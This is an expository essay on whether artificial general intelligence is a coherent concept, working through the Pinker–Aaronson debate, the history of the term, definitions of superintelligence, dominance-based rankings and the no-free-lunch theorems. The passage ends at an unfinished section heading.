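# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent concept?

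## The 2022 dispute and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system competent across a wide range of intellectual tasks. People disagree about how wide the range must be and whose performance sets the standard. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The more ambitious term "superintelligence" refers to a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all intellectual domains. Several large companies say they are trying to build AGI, and a few executives now say that it exists. Some psychologists and computer scientists doubt that the term means anything definite enough to build.

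In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). It includes an essay by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker that states this doubt bluntly, along with a reply and Pinker's answer to it. The two men and several others had been arguing by email about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continues whatever text a user gives it, and whether larger versions of such models would eventually do all the intellectual work that humans do. Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 works from the engineering question of whether scaling (training larger models on more data) is the way to build better AI. People often phrase the engineering question as whether scaling will "get us to" AGI. Pinker thought that version "probably ill-conceived" because he thought the concept of general intelligence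 "meaningless".

### What Pinker claimed

Pinker began by saying that most definitions of AGI are either circular or mystical. His example of a circular one is "smarter than humans in every way", which does not define "smarter". The mystical ones describe AGI as having "a kind of omniscient, omnipotent, and clairvoyant power to solve any problem".

He then complained that no logician had ever set out a normative model of general intelligence. A normative model describes ideal performance, as the rules of probability describe how an ideal reasoner would revise a belief on new evidence. Even the mathematician Alan Turing, on Pinker's account, swapped the question for the problem of fooling an observer. (In the Turing test a judge, conversing by text, tries to tell a machine from a human.)

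Pinker did think intelligence could be respectably defined, provided the definition was in terms of mechanism "rather than magic". He proposed something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information meant performing computations that embody the laws of the world: logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. Attaining a goal meant balancing several goals that trade off against each other. The definition has to mention a goal because a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose on purpose. It has to mention the environment because the same strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules.

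He argued from two premises. The first is that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself, so it has to come from outside the system. The second is that no physical system can foresee everything in the world it inhabits "down to the last butterfly wing-flap". He concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that the future holds no AGI, "just better and better gadgets". He also asked why anyone would want a general system, since people choosing the best autonomous driver don't care whether it would make a good baby-sitter. He thought human intelligence an odd thing for an engineer to copy, because natural selection gave humans a jumble of goals, from comfort to status.

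Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone of superintelligence. But he thought almost anyone would call an AI superintelligent if, for example, it could say whatever Einstein would have said while thinking a thousand times faster. In his view, the only remaining question was the engineering one of whether people can build such an AI.

Pinker replied that the example postponed defining anything. He wrote that treating intelligence as "whatever fools us" or "whatever IQ tests measure", and then worrying about a machine with much more of it, would not bring clarity.

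In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, posted in July, Aaronson relayed a question from his friend Sarah Constantin about the g factor, a statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Pinker had long defended g, and Constantin asked whether it might measure something that still makes sense well beyond the human range. Pinker replied that g is useful for studying differences among people but "completely irrelevant to AI".

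### Where the term came from

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper on arms races for a conference talk. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He did not require them to resemble the brain or to be conscious. He cared whether they could replace people in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle, because he thought that people, who tire and go home, had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. The paper soon fell into obscurity, according to the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang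 says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

The term spread after other people coined it again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and had no good title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI" had two drawbacks. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of systems like Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

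Goertzel liked that the term echoed the g factor. He was less happy with the word "general", since "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", though he added that some systems can be more general than others. The book's definition, as Kahn reports it, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. The system must also be able to handle many sorts of complex problem in different contexts, and to learn how to deal with problems that were unknown when it was built. Kahn objects that the definition doesn't specify what degree is reasonable, or which problems in which contexts count.

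Goertzel and Legg meant to contrast AGI with the AI of their day. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue. Some researchers thought their colleagues had settled for machines that master single tasks, and they wanted to return to the field's original aim of building broadly capable, humanlike ones. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" for everyone who was not explicitly pursuing that aim. She points out that work on supposedly limited goals, such as playing games, later helped the whole field.

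### Three things people call general intelligence

Psychologists use the phrase for g. When a large group of people take many different mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. A statistician can use the correlations between tests to calculate a single score for each person that captures as much of the variation as any one number can. The score measures how a person compares with the other people tested, but it doesn't explain how anyone's mind works. Pinker compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but does not explain how cars move.

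Breadth of competence, by contrast, is how many kinds of task one system can do, and how well. A handyman who can wire a lamp, hang a door and fix a tap has breadth, whether or not people who are good at wiring tend to be good at plumbing. Breadth comes in degrees. Gubrud's definition and the one in Goertzel's book are both about breadth.

The ability to solve any problem does not come in degrees, because a system lacks it if there is even one problem it cannot solve. Pinker calls this ability mystical, and Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, also says that no real system will have it.

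Critics do not always say which of these they are attacking. In Scientific American, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan disputes the idea of g because IQ tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. His objection is about what human test scores mean. The article then presents the psychologist Alison Gopnik as agreeing with him: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." But Gopnik is questioning whether any one mind could be good at everything. She argues that different problems need different abilities, that no single type of intelligence can do everything, and that abilities can even interfere with each other, as when young children learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

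### Four senses of "coherent"

Aaronson said that he and Pinker disagreed about whether there is "a coherent concept" of general intelligence. By July it was clear that they meant different things by "coherent". The word has four senses that need to be distinguished.

- Free of contradiction. "Married bachelor" fails, and nobody needs to go looking for one to find out.
- Recognisable if met. Few people can define a good joke, but most know one when they hear it.
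- Physically possible. A torch that shines forever with no source of power is easy to describe, and people would certainly notice one, but the laws of physics rule it out.
- Picking out one real kind of thing. "Gold" does this and "weed" does not. Weeds exist and any gardener can point to them, but they have no biology in common that sets them apart from other plants. What they share is that somebody doesn't want them there.

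Pinker's complaint shifted among these senses. In June he used the word "meaningless". In July he wrote that of course one could define superintelligence, just as one can define "miracle" or "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and that one could even recognise it, but that it was not coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson replied that for him "coherent" basically means "we could recognize it if we saw it". In that sense, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but presumably impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. He thought Pinker had moved far from his June position.

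Pinker disliked the recognition test, which he thought combined the subjective with the hypothetical. He could just as well claim, he argued, that he would recognise a square circle by its four equal sides and by its points all lying at the same distance from the centre. He then restated his view that superintelligence is incoherent in the way that Superman's powers are, because it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Engineers can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and no single physiology called "superpower" underlies them all. Pinker was denying that superintelligence is coherent in the fourth sense, the one that "weed" also fails.

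The subject also changed, from general intelligence in June to superintelligence in July. A machine that vastly outperforms people at everything is much harder to achieve than one that is competent at a wide range of things, so an argument about one needs a further step before it applies to the other.

### Kinds of definition

A circular definition uses the term it defines, or another term that nobody can understand without first understanding the one being defined. For example, "Comedy is what comedians do" doesn't explain comedy if a comedian is a person who does comedy. Pinker calls the phrase "smarter than humans in every way" circular.

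An operational definition equates a property with the result of a stated test. For example, if a clinic defines fever as a thermometer reading of 38 °C or more, two nurses with working thermometers will rarely disagree about who has a fever. But the definition is only as good as the test. Anyone who defines intelligence as passing the Turing test is using an operational definition.

A functional definition describes what a thing does, and a mechanistic definition describes how it does it. "A device that tells the time" is a functional definition that covers both sundials and wristwatches, while the mechanistic "a device that counts the swings of a pendulum" excludes both. Kahn reports that Legg now defines AGI functionally, as a machine that can do the sorts of mental task people ordinarily manage. A group of Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris also took a functional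 approach in 2023, when they proposed grading AI systems by level. Morris told Scientific American that how the systems produce their outputs is an important scientific question, but the group deliberately graded them on what they can do. Pinker wants a mechanism, "with a makeup that determines what it can and can't do". Much of his dispute with Aaronson is about whether a functional definition is enough.

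The categories overlap. A functional definition becomes operational once somebody attaches a test and a pass mark to it.

### Who relies on the term

OpenAI's charter commits the company to AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell whether it had. The programmer Simon Willison traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the contract counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they appear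 to have dropped the clause. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

American law has begun to use the term as well. Section 1535 of the defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 sets up a Pentagon committee to make policy for, among other things, systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Related terms are changing too. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"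 in most of their documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so a system can count as "Super Intelligence" without being better than humans at anything.

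## Is "smarter than humans in every way" a circular definition?

"Smarter" is an everyday word for "more intelligent", so a reader must already know what intelligence is to understand a definition of general intelligence as being smarter than humans in every way. Pinker, in the essay that Aaronson posted, called this "begging the question of what 'smarter' means".

A definition can contain a comparative without being circular. "A giant is a person much taller than other people" is usable because two people can find out who is taller by standing back to back, without a theory of height. Whether "smarter than humans in every way" is circular therefore depends on whether we can similarly find out which of two systems is smarter without first settling what intelligence is.

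### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

Pinker did not attribute the phrase to anyone, and the best-known definitions of such a machine don't use the word "smarter". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "clever" adds nothing to the definition, since "any man" already includes the clever ones. The definition compares performance, so applying it means listing the intellectual activities, finding out how well the best person does each of them, and checking whether the machine does far better. This is harder than beating any single genius, because the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry.

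The philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped the word "smarter" over time. In the 1990s, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* described a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which is open to Pinker's objection. In 2009, answering a question from the website Edge, he wrote of a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the cognitive performance of humans "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026).

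Good's definition is stricter, because a machine fails it if any human can match the machine at even one activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, so someone has to decide how many and which ones. That decision depends partly on how people divide up the domains. A machine whose only failing is chess endgames falls short in one domain whether chess counts as a single domain or as three (openings, middlegames and endgames), but with three, that domain is a smaller share of the total. This makes Bostrom's definition somewhat vague in borderline cases, but not circular.

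### Ranking systems without defining intelligence

Both definitions rely on dominance. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose three systems take the same four tests, each marked out of 100.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
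| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 79 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 40 | 51.25 | 54.25 |
| C | 95 | 20 | 90 | 30 | 58.75 | 85.75 |

A beats B by 30, 25, 20 and 20 points, so A dominates B. This is clear without defining intelligence or deciding which tests matter most. However an examiner weights the tests, A's overall lead over B will be between 20 and 30 points, provided no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A would still dominate B if the examiner re-marked one of the tests on a different scale, as long as better work still got a higher mark.

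Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C is better on tests 1 and 3 and much worse on tests 2 and 4. To rank them, someone has to multiply each mark by a weight and add up the results. Equal weights put A ahead, by 75 to 58.75. If tests 1 and 3 get 0.45 each and the other two get 0.05 each, C is ahead, by 85.75 to 79. The marks are the same in both cases and don't determine which weights are right.

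Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem has no good solution for intelligence as a whole. They imagine a researcher who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type, and combines a system's results into one number, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. This model might rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

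That seems right about precise scores, but people can disagree about weights and still agree about a ranking. If tests 1 and 3 share one weight and tests 2 and 4 share another, C overtakes A only when tests 1 and 3 carry more than about 78 per cent of the total, so anyone who prefers C has to think that tests 2 and 4 hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a similar comparison when they write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

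On this reading, "smarter than humans in every way" means doing better than humans on every intellectual task. It is an extreme case of dominance, and it doesn't depend on a prior definition of "smart".

This makes superintelligence easier to define than human-level intelligence. According to the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, and might seem "very super-human" rather than human-level. A machine could instead be called human-level if it is competitive with a human overall, with some superhuman talents and some gaps. That is hard to define meaningfully because such a machine compares with a human as C compares with A in the four tests, so its rank depends on how much weight each skill is given.

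### Kelly's argument from many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that because intelligence "is not a single dimension", the phrase "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He thinks people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end, and a future AI louder still. If that were right, we should be able to rank a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, but Kelly knows of no scientific evidence for such a ranking. Animals have different kinds of ability. A squirrel, he writes, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though it is less capable in other ways.

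A post on The New Atlantis defends Kelly with another example. Dogs respond to people's tone of voice, facial expressions and gestures in ways chimpanzees can't match, but dogs can't use tools as crows do. According to the post, whether a dog, a crow or a chimp is more intelligent is "not really a meaningful question".

This may well be right about dogs and crows, since they resemble A and C. But A is better than B on all four dimensions, so those two can be ranked without weights. Having many dimensions means that some pairs can't be ranked this way, but Kelly can call "smarter than humans" meaningless only if no pair can be ranked.

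Kelly also relies on the comparison himself. He predicts that AI systems will exceed humans in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This amounts to a prediction that no machine will ever dominate humans, which could be neither true nor false if the idea of dominating humans made no sense. Similarly, if Kelly is right about the acorns, then "humans are smarter than squirrels in every way" is false and therefore meaningful.

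*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodied this style of argument on April Fools' Day, a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, with seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One proof is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, volume, weight or some complicated formula involving girth. Because there are infinitely many metrics and nobody has picked one, they conclude that future machines will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others, "just as they are today". A footnote concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

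The joke works because a container ship is larger than a person by every usual measure of size, so nobody has to choose which measure to use. The parody shows that Kelly's inference is bad, but not that his prediction is wrong. Height, volume and weight tend to increase together in ordinary objects, but abilities might not. If they don't, a machine that beats humans at everything could be much harder to build than a large ship.

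Kelly also argues that nobody will build such a machine, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He points out that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine yet beats an average human at every physical task. The trade-off argument compares a general machine with specialised machines, but the definitions compare it with humans. Suppose four specialised programs each score 99 on a different one of the four tests. A loses to each of them at its speciality and still dominates B. Kelly's point about physical machines is better evidence because it compares machines with humans. It is a reason to doubt that anyone will build a dominating machine, but doubting that requires understanding what such a machine would be.

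### What counts as an intellectual task

Dominance always depends on a list of tasks, so whoever chooses the list can sometimes choose the winner. For example, C dominates A if the examiner drops tests 2 and 4, but A dominates C if the examiner drops tests 1 and 3 instead.

Good restricts his list to "intellectual" activities, and Bostrom writes of "cognitive" performance. They need some restriction, because people also sprint, digest food and give birth, and nobody thinks a machine has to beat them at that. But if an activity counts as intellectual because it takes intelligence, the definition is again circular in Pinker's sense.

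One way to avoid it is to give the list by pointing. Children learn the word "furniture" from chairs, tables and beds, without hearing a definition, and afterwards most of them can classify a wardrobe. Good does something similar. He states that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and elsewhere in the paper he discusses playing chess, translating, and writing prose and poetry. Bostrom's definition from the 1990s mentions scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A person who had never come across the word "intelligence" could still find out whether a machine translates better than people do. (General wisdom would be harder to check.)

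Defining intelligence by pointing to examples leaves hard cases. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention vision, grasping with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it's unclear whether that belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Excluding such abilities would leave out a large part of most people's mental life and much of what AI researchers have spent decades trying to build.

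Another way is to describe the tasks without mentioning intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explains general intelligence as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan to meet "complex information-processing challenges" in many domains. People can usually tell whether a task consists of processing information without first deciding whether it takes intelligence. This rule includes vision but not digestion, although it remains unclear how complex a challenge has to be. A narrower rule would include only what a person can do through a keyboard and a screen, which would exclude grasping objects.

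These rules produce different lists, and a machine might outperform humans on one list and fail on another. Treating one list as final also comes close to the old formula that intelligence is what the tests test. But unclear boundaries are a different problem from circularity, and often a smaller one. A system that beats humans at every task on the longest list anyone proposes also beats them on every shorter list taken from it, so people who disagree about including vision or grasping would not have to settle that first. (Some formal theories extend the list to every computable environment.) The disagreement matters when a system wins only on a short list.

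### Using humans to define "general"

A more recent charge of circularity concerns the word "general". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that people call humans general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, and humans as a species can apparently specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. In both cases, they write, people are "circularly defining generality in human terms, and then asserting humanity as its paradigm".

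Goldfeder and colleagues think that evolution made humans good at a small set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Software that plays far better than he does is now easy to write, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

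If "general" means "able to do what humans can do", then "humans are general" is true but uninformative, because it means only that humans can do what humans can do. This becomes a fault when someone uses "general" in two senses in the same argument. Humans are proof that a system with the human range of abilities can exist, but citing them as proof that a system can be general in some wider sense changes the meaning of the word partway through the argument.

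Using humans as the standard is not circular in itself, though. Until 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. It was uninformative to say that the bar was a metre long, but people could still learn a table's length by measuring it against a copy of the bar. Similarly, anyone can find out what people are able to do without defining generality.

A better complaint is that choosing humans as the standard looks arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling". People who care whether machines can do human work, as Gubrud did in 1997, have a practical reason to measure machines against humans, whether or not humans are especially general. That reason won't satisfy someone who wants a definition that would suit any intelligent species.

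Goldfeder and colleagues make a further objection that seems weaker. They call it inconsistent for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to describe AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", because a definition limited to human tasks isn't really general. But "general" doesn't ordinarily mean "unlimited". A general practitioner treats a wide range of complaints and sends patients elsewhere for brain surgery. The definition Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead also refers to human tasks. It describes a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any of them and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range.

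Hassabis had already answered an earlier version of their argument, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) is. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They may be right, but this dispute is no longer about circularity, because Hassabis doesn't define "general" in terms of humans. Whether humans are general in his sense is a substantive question, on which the two sides disagree.

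The chess example also supports the other side more than Goldfeder and colleagues seem to notice. In this case "better" is clearer than "good," because whether Carlsen is good at chess depends on the standard, but we can find out whether a program is better than him without choosing one, by having them play a hundred games and counting the wins.

### Hotter things and fitter organisms

People knew that boiling water was hotter than a warm bath long before anyone could define temperature. They built thermometers that roughly agreed with these judgements, then used the thermometers to correct them. For example, a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists didn't define temperature independently of any particular thermometer until the nineteenth century, but using the word "hotter" before then wasn't circular.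 Similarly, people can say that one system is smarter than another before anyone has defined intelligence, provided they have some way to check.

However, heat has a feature that intelligence may lack. When any two objects touch, heat flows from one to the other unless they are equally hot. Every pair can therefore be ranked, and the rankings are consistent, so if the soup is hotter than the tea and the tea is hotter than the milk, the soup is hotter than the milk. That is why a single number can represent how hot something is. Rankings by dominance are also consistent in this way, but they leave out pairs like A and C. Ranking those pairs with a single number for intelligence would require choosing weights. So we can say that A is smarter than B without supposing that intelligence comes in amounts. Pinker complains that people treat intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff that you can have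 in different amounts", and dominance does not support that view.

Evolutionary biologists faced a charge closer to Pinker's, that "survival of the fittest" was empty because biologists identified the fittest organisms as the ones that survived and reproduced. In *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered that fitness is a propensity, a tendency that an organism has because of its physical traits and its environment. They measured it by the number of offspring the organism could be expected to leave, which may differ from the number it actually leaves. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has children, the survivor was lucky rather than fitter. "The fitter organism left more offspring" can therefore be false, so it isn't true by definition.

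The same answer works for "the smarter system did better". If "smarter" refers to a tendency to do well, a test score is evidence of that tendency, and a prediction about the next test can turn out wrong. A student who guesses every answer on a multiple-choice exam might come top once but probably won't again. The parallel is limited here too, because Mills and Beatty could count everything in offspring, whereas marks in chess and marks in translation have no common unit until somebody chooses one.

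Their answer also shows where a version of Pinker's charge still holds. If "smarter" just means "tends to outperform", then saying that A outperforms B because A is smarter is like saying, as the doctor in Molière's play does, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Biologists can explain an animal's higher fitness by pointing to its thick fur or long legs. A similar explanation for A would have to describe how A works, which is the sort of account Pinker wants when he asks for a mechanism.

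People can define a superintelligence by its results without circularity, but they can't then cite its superintelligence to explain those results. A similar limit applies to Good's famous argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. This follows from his definition, because a machine that couldn't outdo human designers wouldn't qualify as ultraintelligent. But nobody could then establish that a machine was ultraintelligent without first checking how well it designs machines. If a machine beat every human at mathematics, translation and chess, Good's definition would give no grounds for expecting it to be good at designing machines as well.

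## Is general intelligence an impossible power to solve any problem?

Pinker also charged that descriptions of AGI, when they aren't circular, are mystical because they credit it with the power to solve any problem. His argument needs two premises, that a general system would have to solve every problem and that no system can. If both are true, a general intelligence is as impossible to build as a perpetual motion machine.

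The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues similarly in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). "There can never be a completely general intelligence," he says, because no system can solve every problem in the world. He is right that no system can do this, but it is less clear why a system would have to in order to count as generally intelligent.

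### Why nothing can solve every problem

Some problems have no general method of solution. In 1936 Turing proved that no checking program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong whichever answer it gave. This limit applies to every computer, however fast, and to people too if brains work by computation. A checker can still be right about many of the programs that people actually write.

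Other problems have a method that takes too long. LeCun's example is the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. As he tells it, the idea was that a program can solve any problem if it can search through candidate solutions and recognise a good one. But the search is usually far too big. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a number of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and a computer can check them all in an instant. With 20 cities, a computer that checks a billion trips a second needs about two years, and with 25 it needs nearly ten million years.

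Those figures assume that the computer tries every trip. Cleverer methods skip most of them, and by 2006 mathematicians had found a route through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem and proved that it was the shortest. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every map, but many of the maps people care about are much easier than the worst ones.

A system may also lack information. Pinker said that no physical system can foresee the world down to the last butterfly wing-flap. No forecaster, however intelligent, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. LeCun agrees that much of the world is unpredictable in detail, but he thinks intelligence is largely the ability to cope with that. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, yet a simple law relates the gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without describing individual molecules. He thinks finding a description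 that leaves out the unpredictable details is "at the root of intelligence". If so, missing information limits what a general intelligence could know, but it is no reason to think one is impossible.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

People who deny that anything could be general often cite a set of mathematical results from the 1990s, the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known ones, which are about search. Suppose a program has to find the best of a finite number of options by trying them one at a time. It learns an option's value only by trying it, and it never tries the same option twice. A "problem" is any way of assigning values to the options. Take two search programs, a and b, and any sequence of values d that a program might see in its first m tries. Wolpert and Macready showed that

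$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, b)$$

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, and P is the probability that the program sees d on that problem. In other words, over all problems taken together, both programs see each run of good and bad values equally often. Any score that depends only on the values they find must therefore come out the same on average. (The theorem ignores computing time.) A program that looks for a summit by always going uphill does no better, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that always goes downhill.

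Wolpert had already proved similar theorems about learning from examples, and a small case shows why they hold. Three inputs are each labelled 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. One learner always repeats the second label, and another always guesses its opposite.

| Labels | "Repeat" guesses | Result | "Switch" guesses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
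| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | right | 1 | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | 1 | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | 0 | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | right | 0 | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | right | 1 | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | 1 | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | 0 | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | right | 0 | wrong |

If the first two labels are 0 and 0, only two of the eight possibilities remain, 000 and 001. Any guess will be right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true of every other pair of first labels, so each rule is right in four of the eight cases, as is any other rule, however sophisticated. The learner can't infer anything about the third label from the first two, because the full list contains both possible third labels for every pair.

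### Equal weights and the actual world

The figure of 50 per cent depends on giving all eight possibilities equal weight. If 000 and 111 each turn up 30 per cent of the time, and the other six share the remaining 40 per cent equally, the "repeat" rule is right about 73 per cent of the time and the "switch" rule about 27 per cent. The "repeat" rule does better only because the sequences it predicts correctly are now more common.

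Wolpert and Macready knew this. They wrote that the problems a practitioner faces certainly won't all be equally likely, and that how well a program does depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it gets. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search programs tie on a finite set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling any problem's values among the options must always give a problem in the set. Of the 255 non-empty sets that can be made from the eight possibilities in the table, only 15 pass the shuffling test, and the proportion shrinks to almost nothing as problems grow. Igel and Toussaint think that problems of practical interest are unlikely to pass it. Maps of real countryside don't pass, because neighbouring points on a hillside have similar heights, and cutting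 a map into tiny squares and shuffling them would not produce a map of any countryside.

Averaging over every possible problem means averaging mostly over noise. A string has a pattern if a short program, such as "print a million zeros", can reproduce it, and there are far fewer short programs than long strings. A formula in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that, of all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten digits shorter than itself. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) likewise notes that if all search problems are weighted equally, nearly all the weight falls on functions that are almost random. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the theorems' assumption of equal weights "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations" and would make all general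 learning futile, contrary to experience.

If simpler patterns get more weight, as Occam's razor suggests, then some learners do beat others on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes one that does well on every kind of structured problem. But a computer could only approach that learner's answers over time, without ever finishing the calculation.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems don't recommend equal weights, but he isn't satisfied by this kind of reply. He argues that such work just assumes a particular set of weights, and that showing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't by itself favour any particular method. If 001 and 110 were the common cases in the table, the "switch" rule would be the one scoring 73 per cent. To justify a method, someone has to say which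 regularities the world has, a difficulty he traces to David Hume's doubts about whether past experience can justify predictions.

In Wolpert's favourite example, those doubts extend to choosing a method by testing it. Two scientists test several methods of prediction on data the methods haven't seen. One adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Nobody would follow the second scientist, but Wolpert says nobody has managed to write down the assumption that justifies following the first.

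If the theorems were a reason to reject general intelligence, they would therefore be an equally good reason to reject science. They would also count against narrow AI. Averaged over all possible labellings of new pictures, a program that learns only to recognise cats does no better than a coin flip. It works in practice because pictures of cats resemble each other. Likewise, a system that could learn any task for which the world supplies usable patterns would be "specialised" in the sense that it would fail on patternless problems, but it could still learn to do nearly everything anyone wants done. The theorems don't show whether such a system is possible.

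LeCun uses the same facts about randomness to argue for the opposite conclusion. He says that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, so only a small number of all conceivable tasks are learnable. But the remaining tasks have nothing in them to learn.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

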